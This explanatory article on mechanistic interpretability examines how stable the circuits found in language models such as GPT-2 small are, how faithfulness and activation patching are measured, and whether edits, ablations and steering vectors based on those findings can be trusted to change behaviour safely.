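# How robust the circuits and features found inside neural networks are, and whether they can be safely edited

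## What circuits and features are, and what it means to edit them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training data, but training sets its weights, the millions or billions of numbers its behaviour depends on. People can't read these numbers the way they read a program. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe the field's aim as reverse engineering, which means recovering an algorithm that a person can follow from the learned weights.

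Much of this work looks for circuits and features. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers credit with one behaviour. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity that they take to stand for one concept. If such findings are accurate, they suggest that researchers could change an unwanted behaviour by finding the parts behind it and altering only those. The risks of this approach are easiest to see in a small case that many researchers have examined.

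### The network and the task

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, can complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification (IOI) and traced how the model does it.

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. That vector then passes through 12 layers. Each layer adds something to the vector and overwrites nothing, and the running total at each token position is the residual stream. Leaving out a normalisation step, one layer does this:

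$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The attention part consists of 12 attention heads, which move information between positions. At each token, a head gives every earlier token a weight (it "attends" to those with large weights), then copies a transformed version of the information at those tokens into the current position. Separate matrices in the head control where it attends and what it copies. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part works on one position at a time and transforms the information already there. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

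TransformerLens is a software library that lets researchers read and overwrite a model's internal values. Its public notebook *Exploratory Analysis Demo* uses a version of the sentence in which John gives away a bottle of milk. The model gives Mary a logit of 18.09 and John 15.35, which correspond to probabilities of 70% and 4.5%. The usual score for the task is the logit difference, here 2.74. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 sentences from 15 templates and found a mean logit difference of 3.56. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases.

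The logit difference is a steadier measure than the probability of "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. Each component adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference, because all components add their outputs to the same residual stream. The logit difference also cancels out the effect of any component that raises both names equally, such as one that only detects that a name should come next. However, an intervention that damages the model indiscriminately can lower the wrong name's logit and so look like an improvement.

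### The original IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads mostly produce its answer. Together, these heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

| Group of heads | Number | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | word after the first "John" | record that "John" came just before |
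| Duplicate token | 3 | second "John" | attend to the first "John" and mark the name as repeated |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | produce the same mark by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | collect the mark and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
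| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | take over the copying when someone ablates the name movers |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject of the sentence, John. The four S-inhibition heads carry two signals, the identity of the repeated person and the position of the first mention. The position signal affects the final score more than twice as much. There is also quite direct evidence that the name mover heads copy names. When Wang and colleagues passed names through only those heads' copying matrices, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

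They built the circuit largely by hand, working backwards from the logits. Circuit discovery now usually means an automated procedure that scores components or connections and keeps the most important ones. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran such a procedure repeatedly on a different copying task and got circuits that differed in structure but did the same computation. Anyone who refers to "the circuit" for a task is therefore assuming that there is only one.

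### Activation patching, in three runs

Most circuit discovery, including on the IOI task, relies on activation patching, which copies an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another to measure that value's effect.

In the clean run, the experimenter gives the model "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" and saves every internal value. The corrupted run uses the same sentence with "Mary gave the bag to", which changes the correct answer from Mary to John. The TransformerLens notebook uses eight such prompts and scores each by taking the logit of the clean prompt's correct answer and subtracting the logit of the other name. The score averages +3.55 in the clean run and −3.55 in the corrupted run.

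The patched run starts from the corrupted sentence again. This time the experimenter overwrites one internal value, say the output of one head, with the value saved from the clean run, and lets the model compute everything after it as usual. The result goes onto a scale from the corrupted score to the clean one:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

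A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means patching this single value restored the whole behaviour. A patched logit difference of zero, where the two names have equal logits, gives a recovery of 0.5.

Repeating the patched run for every layer and position shows where the recovery comes from. In the early layers, nearly all of it comes from the position of the repeated name, the second "John". Around layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0), it shifts to the final "to". Patching one head at a time picks out several heads, including head 9 in layer 7 and heads 6 and 10 in layer 8, which are three of the four S-inhibition heads. This quick and fairly crude sweep matches the much more laborious original analysis on the middle of the circuit, which is some evidence for the circuit.

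Denoising copies clean values into a corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted values into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary. The two tests can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that needs both A and B. Denoising A alone doesn't restore C, because B is still corrupted, but noising either one breaks C. If C needs only one of the two, denoising either one restores C, but noising A alone has no effect because B is still intact. An experimenter who ran only the noising test would wrongly conclude that A plays no role.

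The choice of corrupted sentence also matters. Swapping which name is repeated leaves much unchanged, including the fact that the sentence calls for a name, so the patch will miss any component that handles only what stayed the same. A result therefore applies to the difference between two sets of prompts and is not guaranteed to hold for others. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared scores and corruption methods on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that these choices could change which components appeared to matter.

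### Ablation and faithfulness

Ablating a component means replacing its output with one of several possible substitutes so that the component no longer contributes what it normally would.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. This is the simplest option, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of sentences, which removes only the information that varies across the set. Wang and colleagues used the IOI templates with three unrelated names as their reference set. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The average over such sentences still encodes that a name appears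 in a given position, but not which name it is or that one of the names occurs twice. Averaging over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the repetition, because every one of them repeats a name. Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's value on one other input. This is the same operation as noising when that input is a corrupted sentence, and Miller and colleagues use "resample ablation" and "activation patching" interchangeably.

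The standard way to test a circuit is to ablate everything else in the network and measure how closely the circuit reproduces the full network's output. This measure is called faithfulness. On IOI, it is the share of the logit difference that remains, which was 87% for the 26 heads.

That figure needs two qualifications. First, Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left every MLP layer running. When they ablated all the MLP layers after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the circuit depends on components it does not describe. Second, they set a harder test, called completeness, which requires that removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full network hurt both about equally. The circuit passed for randomly chosen heads and for whole groups of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the circuit and the network as much as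 3.09 apart in logit difference, nearly the size of the whole effect. The circuit therefore leaves out some of what the network uses to get the right answers.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

Heads and layers are convenient units, but they seldom line up with single concepts. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations, with the directions nearly at right angles, an arrangement known as superposition. One neuron then responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

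$$a = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = aW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature, and each entry of $a$ is the strength of one feature on the current input. Training minimises the error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the total size of $a$, which pushes most entries to zero. The dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as the vector has entries, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers use such findings. For GPT-2 small that would mean roughly 12,000 to 98,000 features per layer. The reconstruction is never exact, and Zhang and colleagues warn that small errors can accumulate as later layers process them.

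### Three ways to act on a finding

The IOI circuit does allow some control. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with values from sentences in which the two people had swapped roles. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favoured the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favoured the right one.

Most interventions meant to change a model's behaviour take one of three forms. The most direct is to ablate a component or feature, or scale its output up or down, while the model runs. Zhang and colleagues describe a multilingual model that switched to English when researchers set the neurons specific to Chinese to zero.

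A weight edit is a small change to a network's weights, meant to alter one fact or behaviour. The person editing chooses which weights may change, then searches for values that produce the new behaviour on one set of examples and keep the old behaviour on another.

A steering vector is a direction added to or removed from a model's activations while the model runs. Researchers often compute one by averaging the residual stream over prompts that show some trait, such as honesty, and subtracting the average over prompts that show its opposite. They then add a multiple of the result to the residual stream on new inputs.

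Ablation and steering take little compute and are reversible, but Zhang and colleagues judge them more sensitive than weight edits to the wording of the prompt. They rate weight edits as stronger and longer-lasting, with few side effects if the edit hits the right place. They expect few side effects partly because many editing methods explicitly penalise changes elsewhere. However, the methods apply this penalty only on chosen examples, so behaviour outside those examples still needs measuring.

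### What "robust" and "safe" would mean

"Robust" can mean several things here, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A finding is robust to the data and settings of the search if other example sentences, another kind of ablation or another cut-off would turn up the same parts. It may still not hold for new kinds of input. A search over the same 15 templates could return the same 26 heads every time, and those heads might still explain the model's behaviour only on those templates. Wang and colleagues tested one variation by inserting a sentence that repeats the other name, so that "Mary had a good day" comes between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated John's name instead. The circuit had led them to expect such errors, which is evidence in its favour, but the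 S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis had not covered.

A finding can also depend on the intervention used to test it. An ablation shows what a network does without a component, which is a poor guide to what the component did before if other components change their behaviour in response. Finally, a finding may not hold after the weights change, and companies and users routinely change them by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on new data.

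A safe edit should work on all the inputs where the behaviour matters, including rewordings and cases that nobody thought to test. For example, an edit has failed if it stops a model from giving dangerous instructions in English but not in French.

An edit should also leave everything else unchanged, a property known as locality. The IOI heads show why this is hard. Most of the name movers, in all their varieties, also affect the next-token prediction on repeated strings of random tokens, where there is no indirect object to find. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced a similar circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium and concluded that part of it is a general procedure for copying one item from a list of options. Removing those heads to stop IOI would probably damage other kinds of copying too. Tests can only check a sample of the model's other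 behaviors, because there is no limit to how many there are.

Lastly, the change should persist. Ablations and steering vectors work only while someone applies them, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without them. A weight edit stays in the saved model, but later fine-tuning can change those weights again.

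## Why repeated searches return different circuits

Circuit discovery is now mostly automated, so researchers can repeat a search with slightly different data or settings and compare the results. They usually get a different circuit, sometimes one that has almost nothing in common with the first.

How much these differences matter for editing depends on their cause. If they come from noise, more data or a better method should shrink them. But if the network contains several routes to the same answer, more data won't single one out, and editing one route may leave the others working.

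### Score, average, cut

Most automated searches score each connection on each input, average the scores over a dataset, and keep the connections with the largest averages. In GPT-2 small, they choose from 32,491 connections, counting each attention head's query, key and value inputs separately. The queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the values determine what it copies.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the score as a natural indirect effect, a statistical term for the part of a cause's effect that passes through one intermediate step. For a connection $e$, it is

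$$S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}}) = Y\big(x, M_e(x_{\text{corr}})\big) - Y\big(x, M_e(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the clean input, $x_{\text{corr}}$ is the corrupted input, $M_e$ is the value the connection carries, and $Y$ is a measure of the output, such as the logit difference. The score is the change in $Y$ from noising that one connection, which means replacing its clean value with its corrupted one. If the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run and 3.1 after the replacement, the score is −0.4. The score depends on both inputs, so a connection has a separate score for each pair.

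Exact scores are expensive. Two runs per connection per input come to about 65 million runs of GPT-2 small for a dataset of 1,000 sentences. Edge attribution patching (EAP; "edge" is the usual word for a connection in these papers) estimates the score from a gradient instead:

$$S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}}) \approx \big(M_e(x_{\text{corr}}) - M_e(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial M_e}\bigg|_{x}$$

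The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the connection's value changes slightly. EAP multiplies that rate by the full change in value, which is a first-order Taylor approximation. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every connection. The estimate is good if the output changes linearly between the two values. If the response has levelled off at the clean input, the gradient there is close to zero, and EAP gives the connection a low score even if replacing it would have a large effect. A popular variant, EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients"), reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted input and the clean one.

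### How noisy scores become different circuits

Méloux and colleagues computed both exact and EAP scores on GPT-2 small. The exact scores of a typical connection had a standard deviation of about half their mean, so the connection could matter a lot for one sentence and much less for another of the same kind. With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so the approximation adds noise to scores that already vary. The exact calculation was practical only on this model and two tasks, IOI and Greater-Than (completing a range of years with a later year).

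Averaging over inputs helps, but having to include or exclude each connection at a cut-off undoes some of the benefit. If a connection's scores have a standard deviation equal to their mean, an average over 100 inputs is typically off by about 10%. That is accurate enough to tell an important connection from a useless one. But connections just above the cut-off have nearly the same averages as those just below it, so a 10% error can swap many of them.

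The usual measure of similarity between two circuits is Jaccard overlap, the number of connections they share divided by the number of distinct connections in the two combined. Suppose two circuits have 200 connections each and share 15. Together they contain 200 + 200 − 15 = 385 distinct connections, so their overlap is 15/385 = 0.039. Overlap can be fairly low even when circuits share many connections. If these two shared half their connections, their overlap would be only 0.33, and they would need to share about 178 to reach 0.8.

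Méloux and colleagues used bootstrap resampling to test how much the choice of examples affects which circuit is found. They drew 100 new datasets with replacement from each original dataset and ran the search again on each. A typical new dataset repeated some examples and left out about a third of the original ones. Across three models and three tasks, the circuits had a mean overlap of 0.561. Two circuits of 200 connections each would share about 144 at that level of overlap. The researchers tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable.

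Oddly, the circuits overlapped slightly more with paraphrased prompts (mean 0.799) than with new datasets from the same sentence generators (0.790). Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual connections. That may be true, but they did not paraphrase the prompts for one of the tasks, subject-verb agreement, so the two averages cover different sets of tasks.

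The circuit found also depends on the search settings. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, seven EAP variants returned IOI circuits whose overlap with the most typical one was as low as 0.071. These circuits had between 3 and 12 connections and gave a different output from the full model on at least 69% of inputs. Because they fail to reproduce the model's behaviour, their disagreement is weak evidence about how well good circuits would agree.

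*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner example, using another widely used search called ACDC. ACDC works backwards from the output, tries removing one connection at a time, and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold. Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within a layer, which is arbitrary because those heads run in parallel. On IOI, the circuits averaged 353 connections and about 91% accuracy, but only 174 of the 608 connections found in at least one circuit appeared in all of them.

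### Noise that a better score removes, and differences that it doesn't

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces part of the instability to a flaw in EAP-IG. That method multiplies the average gradient by the total change in a connection's value, as if the value changed at a steady rate along the path from the corrupted input to the clean one. Suppose the value goes from 0 to 9 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 1, and from 9 to 10 in the second half, where the gradient is 0. EAP-IG gives 10 × 0.5 = 5, but the output has changed by 9. The paper's method, CEAP, multiplies each step's gradient by the change in value over that step, which gives 9 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 9.

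CEAP was tested on four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from a pool of about 10,000, with a separate search on each sample. Across four models and three tasks, its circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about equally faithful. Some of the variation between samples was therefore avoidable.

Collecting more data does not remove the variation between sentence templates. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each individual prompt in a subject-verb agreement task on GPT-2 small, and the prompts fell into two groups according to their template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between the two. An average over a mixed dataset therefore describes a blend of the two groups, and adding data only makes the estimate of that blend more precise.

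This matters for controlling models. When Wu and colleagues took a circuit that promoted plural verbs on one sentence and patched it on another, the model favoured the singular. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because the possible templates are endless. Three simple tasks in small models are weak evidence for such a general claim, but the example shows that an intervention found on one kind of sentence can have the opposite effect on another.

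### Varying every setting at once

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts using the same model and software would report compatible findings. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. A circuit would be natural evidence to include, but it would be weak evidence if a second analyst could report a contradictory one.

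Mahale listed the published options for seven choices: the discovery objective, the ablation type, the source of corrupted inputs, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random sample of prompts. The preregistered plan had 18,480 combinations, all on GPT-2 small and IOI. One of the seven discovery objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the rule for choosing a size. The other 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about where in the network the behaviour is located and how spread out it is.

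Two combinations picked at random gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, at 41.1%, was that the behaviour came from a widely distributed set of components in the early layers. The next most common, at 28.5%, was that it came from a sparse set in the late layers. The most effective single rule, requiring every analyst to use the same evaluation metric, only reduced the rate of disagreement to 59.4%.

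The median overlap between Mahale's circuits was 4%, but this is weak evidence that searches for circuits of similar size disagree, because much of the low overlap comes from differences in size. The circuits had anywhere from 10 to 10,000 connections, and the overlap of two circuits can't exceed the smaller size divided by the larger. A circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 has an overlap of only 0.1% with it. Mahale's counts imply that in about 47% of pairs, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other, so their overlap couldn't exceed 4% whatever connections they contained.

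Circuit size also distorts the comparison between discovered and random circuits. In the pooled data, random circuits gave more consistent claims than discovered ones, because a large random circuit touches every head and MLP layer and so always leads to the same claim. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, discovered circuits were more consistent on average, with claims differing in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. But the result varied with size. Discovered circuits were more consistent than random ones up to 200 connections, but less consistent from 500 to 2,000. At every size below 5,000 connections, between 34% and 58% of pairs of discovered circuits gave different claims. The searches clearly pick up real information, but two analysts who had agreed on a size would still often contradict each other.

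Mahale also tested whether the circuits behaved alike by recording which examples each one got right. Pairs of circuits had the same result, right or wrong, on 60% of examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.015. Low agreement is expected among the smallest circuits, because their accuracy was about 51% on a choice between two names, which is close to guessing, and about a third of the circuits had just 10 connections. But kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, including sizes where accuracy reached 95%.

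The study covers one model and one task. Mahale planned to repeat it on a second model but had not done so as of August 2026.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed only the words in the prompts. In their copying task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and must then produce the target. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a control condition with a natural mix. They ran ACDC on three separate samples for each condition in five models of the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

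Average overlaps ranged from 0.37 in the largest model to 0.79 in the smallest. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032, a gap that was statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were also bigger. Someone looking only at structure could easily conclude that these models process rare and common words differently.

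Functional tests, however, suggest little specialisation by band. Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the connections that appeared in all five bands and added those that appeared in only one. The additions raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own, whereas specialised connections should have helped mainly with their own. The researchers also copied the residual stream at the final position from an example in one band into an example from another. In the models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the inserted example at least 94% of the time, about as often across bands as within one.

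The circuits also share a working core, although how well it works depends on how it is defined. Connections found in all five conditions recovered from 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. Connections found in at least three of the five closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Some connections are apparently interchangeable, and each search keeps a different selection of them.

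A method that never detects a difference would produce the same reassuring results, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a test case with a known difference. They trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and recall an answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The same procedure then found circuits that overlapped by 0.79 within the same rule and 0.21 between rules, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in an artificial setting where the separation is clean.

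The way a researcher tests a circuit can hide all of this. An edge-level test keeps only the connections that the search selected. A source-level test keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection, so many unselected connections stay active. On the core common to all five conditions, accuracy was 12% to 62% in the edge-level test and 51% to 99% in the source-level test. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the difference was 85 percentage points. Many published circuits have passed only the more lenient kind of test. For the original IOI result, for example, Wang and colleagues kept or ablated whole heads. Faithfulness scores also depend on the ablation method, so a single percentage is hard to interpret without a description of the test.

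### Whether both studies can be right

Mahale regards the copying result as the most serious objection to the specification study, because conflicting claims about the circuits might not matter much if they all do the same computation. The reply is that interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same examples, but the kappa of 0.015 means that these circuits agree barely more often than chance would predict.

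But the circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues might fail that test as well. In models above 70 million parameters, pairs of circuits matched on 78% to 93% of examples, which is about what unrelated mistakes would produce. The circuits were right on 88% to 96% of examples on average, depending on the model. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time and make unrelated mistakes will match on 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of examples. If each is right 96% of the time, they will match on 92%.

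This doesn't refute the copying result, because the evidence from transfer and from swapping activations is separate and much stronger. Two circuits can share a mechanism and still make different mistakes if the mistakes depend on which minor connections each search happened to drop. So a low kappa is poor evidence that two circuits use different mechanisms, and high raw agreement is poor evidence that they share one.

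The two studies also compared different sets of circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose a threshold for each model that reasonably balanced size and faithfulness, and in models with more than 70 million parameters every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale varied the method, the ablation and the size, and retained many circuits that barely do the task. Both findings can be right, because careful searches with one method can return interchangeable circuits for a simple behaviour, while the range of methods in common use returns circuits that support contradictory descriptions.

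In the copying study, the researchers ablated each of the 75 circuits separately and left the rest of the network intact. Accuracy fell to zero for 69 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the other six. This is encouraging for editing, because ablating any one of the circuits would have been enough to disable the behaviour. The study did not examine what else the ablations would have broken.

### When more data would not help

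Non-identifiability means that several explanations fit the evidence equally well. Unlike sampling noise, which shrinks as the dataset grows, it would remain even with unlimited data.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a tiny network whose input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If one node is ablated to zero, the other still reproduces the output perfectly. The network therefore has two completely faithful one-node circuits, even with no noise. Because they are the same size, a preference for small circuits doesn't favor either one.

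Intervening on individual nodes can distinguish these circuits. When $X$ is 1, setting $A$ to 0 in the full network does not change the output, because $B$ still works. The circuit that contains only $A$ wrongly predicts an output of 0. When $X$ is 0, setting $A$ to 1 changes the output to 1, which the circuit that contains only $B$ fails to predict. Only the circuit with both nodes correctly predicts the result of every such intervention. Some non-identifiability therefore comes from testing only a circuit's overall output, and it disappears when researchers also test individual components. Anyone editing the network needs those tests anyway, since deleting $A$ alone would not change the output.

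In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues showed that the problem also arises in trained networks. They trained very small networks on simple logical functions and enumerated every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Nobody can enumerate the circuits in a language model, so the cause of instability is harder to establish there. In their later work on estimation, Méloux and colleagues note that unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it.

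Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for different circuits that do the same task. Their method adjusts a mask over the connections until the remaining subgraph does the task with all other connections set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first result. On IOI, they found two subgraphs, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both scored the right name higher every time. The two shared 96 of their 2,351 distinct connections, or 4.1%. Random subgraphs of those sizes would share about 46 connections.

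This shows that sparse subgraphs capable of doing IOI are plentiful. GPT-2 may not normally use them all, because a search that optimises for correct answers may assemble a shortcut. Chen and colleagues found a subgraph with only three connections that gets 86.7% of IOI prompts right. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer and head 7 of layer 10 to the output. Wang and colleagues had classed that head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the name it attends to. In the three-connection version, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it should attend to every token equally. Because "John" appears twice in the prompt, the head would then lower its logit more than that of "Mary", leaving "Mary" ahead. If so, the subgraph gets the right answer in a way that has little to do with how the intact model does.

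Results from different search objectives support this reading. With another mask-based search, circuits from different runs on IOI had a minimum overlap of 0.064 when they only had to perform the task correctly, and 0.34 when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every next token. Requiring a closer match to the full model rules out many of the alternative circuits, though far from all.

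The model's uncertainty about its answer may also contribute. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits made of individual neurons are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

### Keeping only what survives a vote

One remedy for unstable circuits is to run the search many times and keep the parts it selects repeatedly. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical guarantee to this approach. The method makes 1,000 random subsamples of the dataset, deleting each example with a fixed probability, and runs an existing search on each one. It certifies a component or connection as part of the circuit if the share of subsamples in which the search selected it is above a threshold, and as outside the circuit if the share in which the search did not select it is above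 the same threshold. Otherwise, the method abstains and leaves it out of the circuit.

The guarantee concerns edits to the dataset, where one edit adds, removes or replaces one example. With threshold $\tau$ and deletion probability $p_{\text{del}}$, it covers any combination of up to $r$ edits:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

For a threshold of 0.95 and a deletion probability of 0.9, the fraction is log 0.55 / log 0.9 = 5.67, which rounds down to $r = 5$. Changing five examples can affect a subsample only if at least one of the five is in it. All five are absent with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so the change affects at most 41% of subsamples. A 95% vote can therefore fall to 54% at worst, which is still a majority. With a sixth edit, it could fall to 48%.

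The procedure also improved the circuits. Anani and colleagues applied it to EAP-IG on language tasks in GPT-2 small. On new prompts of the same kind, the certified circuits matched the ordinary ones' 100% accuracy with 58% fewer connections on IOI and 75% fewer on Greater-Than. On a harder version of IOI with added distractions, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. For each task, they chose the threshold and deletion probability that scored best, so these results probably overstate the gains somewhat.

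In an image classifier, certified circuits averaged 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits, and were about half the size. A plain majority vote over the same subsamples also improved on the ordinary circuits, but by less, so the high threshold adds something beyond averaging. But the accuracy measure is fairly lenient. It tests the circuit for "crocodile" only on pictures of crocodiles, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. This may be why certified circuits reached 94% on a set of deliberately difficult photographs on which the whole network scored 7%.

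Anani and colleagues prove that the majority vote on a certified connection stays on the same side after the edits, which is weaker than their claim that the certified decision stays the same. A connection whose vote fell from 95% to 54% would still have a majority, but the method would now abstain on it and drop it from the circuit. The guarantee does not cover connections on which the method originally abstained, and some of these could enter the circuit after an edit.

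A large $r$ can also mean less than it seems to. For Greater-Than, the deletion probability was 0.99 and the dataset had 100 prompts, which gives an $r$ of 50. At that deletion probability, a subsample contains one prompt on average, and more than a third of subsamples should contain none.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the choices that Mahale varied. It applies to one search method with one kind of ablation and one rule for circuit size, and a different method could produce a different certified circuit. It can't rule out non-identifiability either. In the network where $A$ and $B$ both copy the input, a search that always breaks ties in favour of $A$ would select $A$ in every subsample, so the vote would be unanimous even though $B$ could still produce the same output after someone deleted $A$.

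## How well circuits predict the network on new inputs

A circuit might still predict what the network does even if another search would have found a different circuit. Researchers test this by keeping the circuit fixed and changing the inputs. The results depend heavily on how they measure the match between circuit and network.

### What a faithfulness score measures

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a typical score, which compares three versions of the network:

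$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is a measure of the output, such as the average logit difference. Its value is $m(G)$ for the full network, $m(C)$ after ablating everything outside the circuit, and $m(\varnothing)$ after ablating the circuit as well. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full network on this measure, and 0 means it does no better than a fully ablated network. Scores can exceed 1 or fall below 0.

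The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for IOI is $m(C)/m(G)$, which assumes that the logit difference between the two names is zero in a fully ablated network. This is reasonable if the substitute values come from sentences about three unrelated people. If they instead come from sentences in which Mary and John have swapped roles, the fully ablated network might have a logit difference of −3.5. With a logit difference of 3.5 for the full network and 3.0 for the circuit, $m(C)/m(G)$ is 3.0/3.5 = 86%, while the formula above gives 6.5/7.0 = 93%. Reaching 3.0 would also be harder, because everything outside the circuit would now push the output towards John.

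The type of ablation also determines how much of the task the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues showed this on a tiny transformer whose weights came from a compiled program, so they knew how it worked. It reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every input, so resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy and the connection looks unnecessary, whereas it looks essential under zero ablation, which destroys the information.

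Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct one and concluded that three search methods failed to fully recover it. All three methods used or approximated resample ablation, however. Miller and colleagues adapted two of them to score individual connections, then compared all three with the resample-ablation circuit instead, and each method recovered it perfectly.

### Six choices and three circuits

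Miller and colleagues listed six choices that anyone testing a circuit by ablation has to make.

| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Size of the units | heads and MLP layers, separate head inputs, neurons, features |
| What to ablate | a component's whole output, one connection, a full path from input to output |
| Substitute value | zero, random noise, an average, the value on another input |
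| Token positions | all of them, or only those outside the circuit's description |
| Direction | remove the signal from a clean run, or restore it in a corrupted run |
| Target | the circuit, or everything outside it |

They surveyed seven earlier papers, and no two had made the same six choices.

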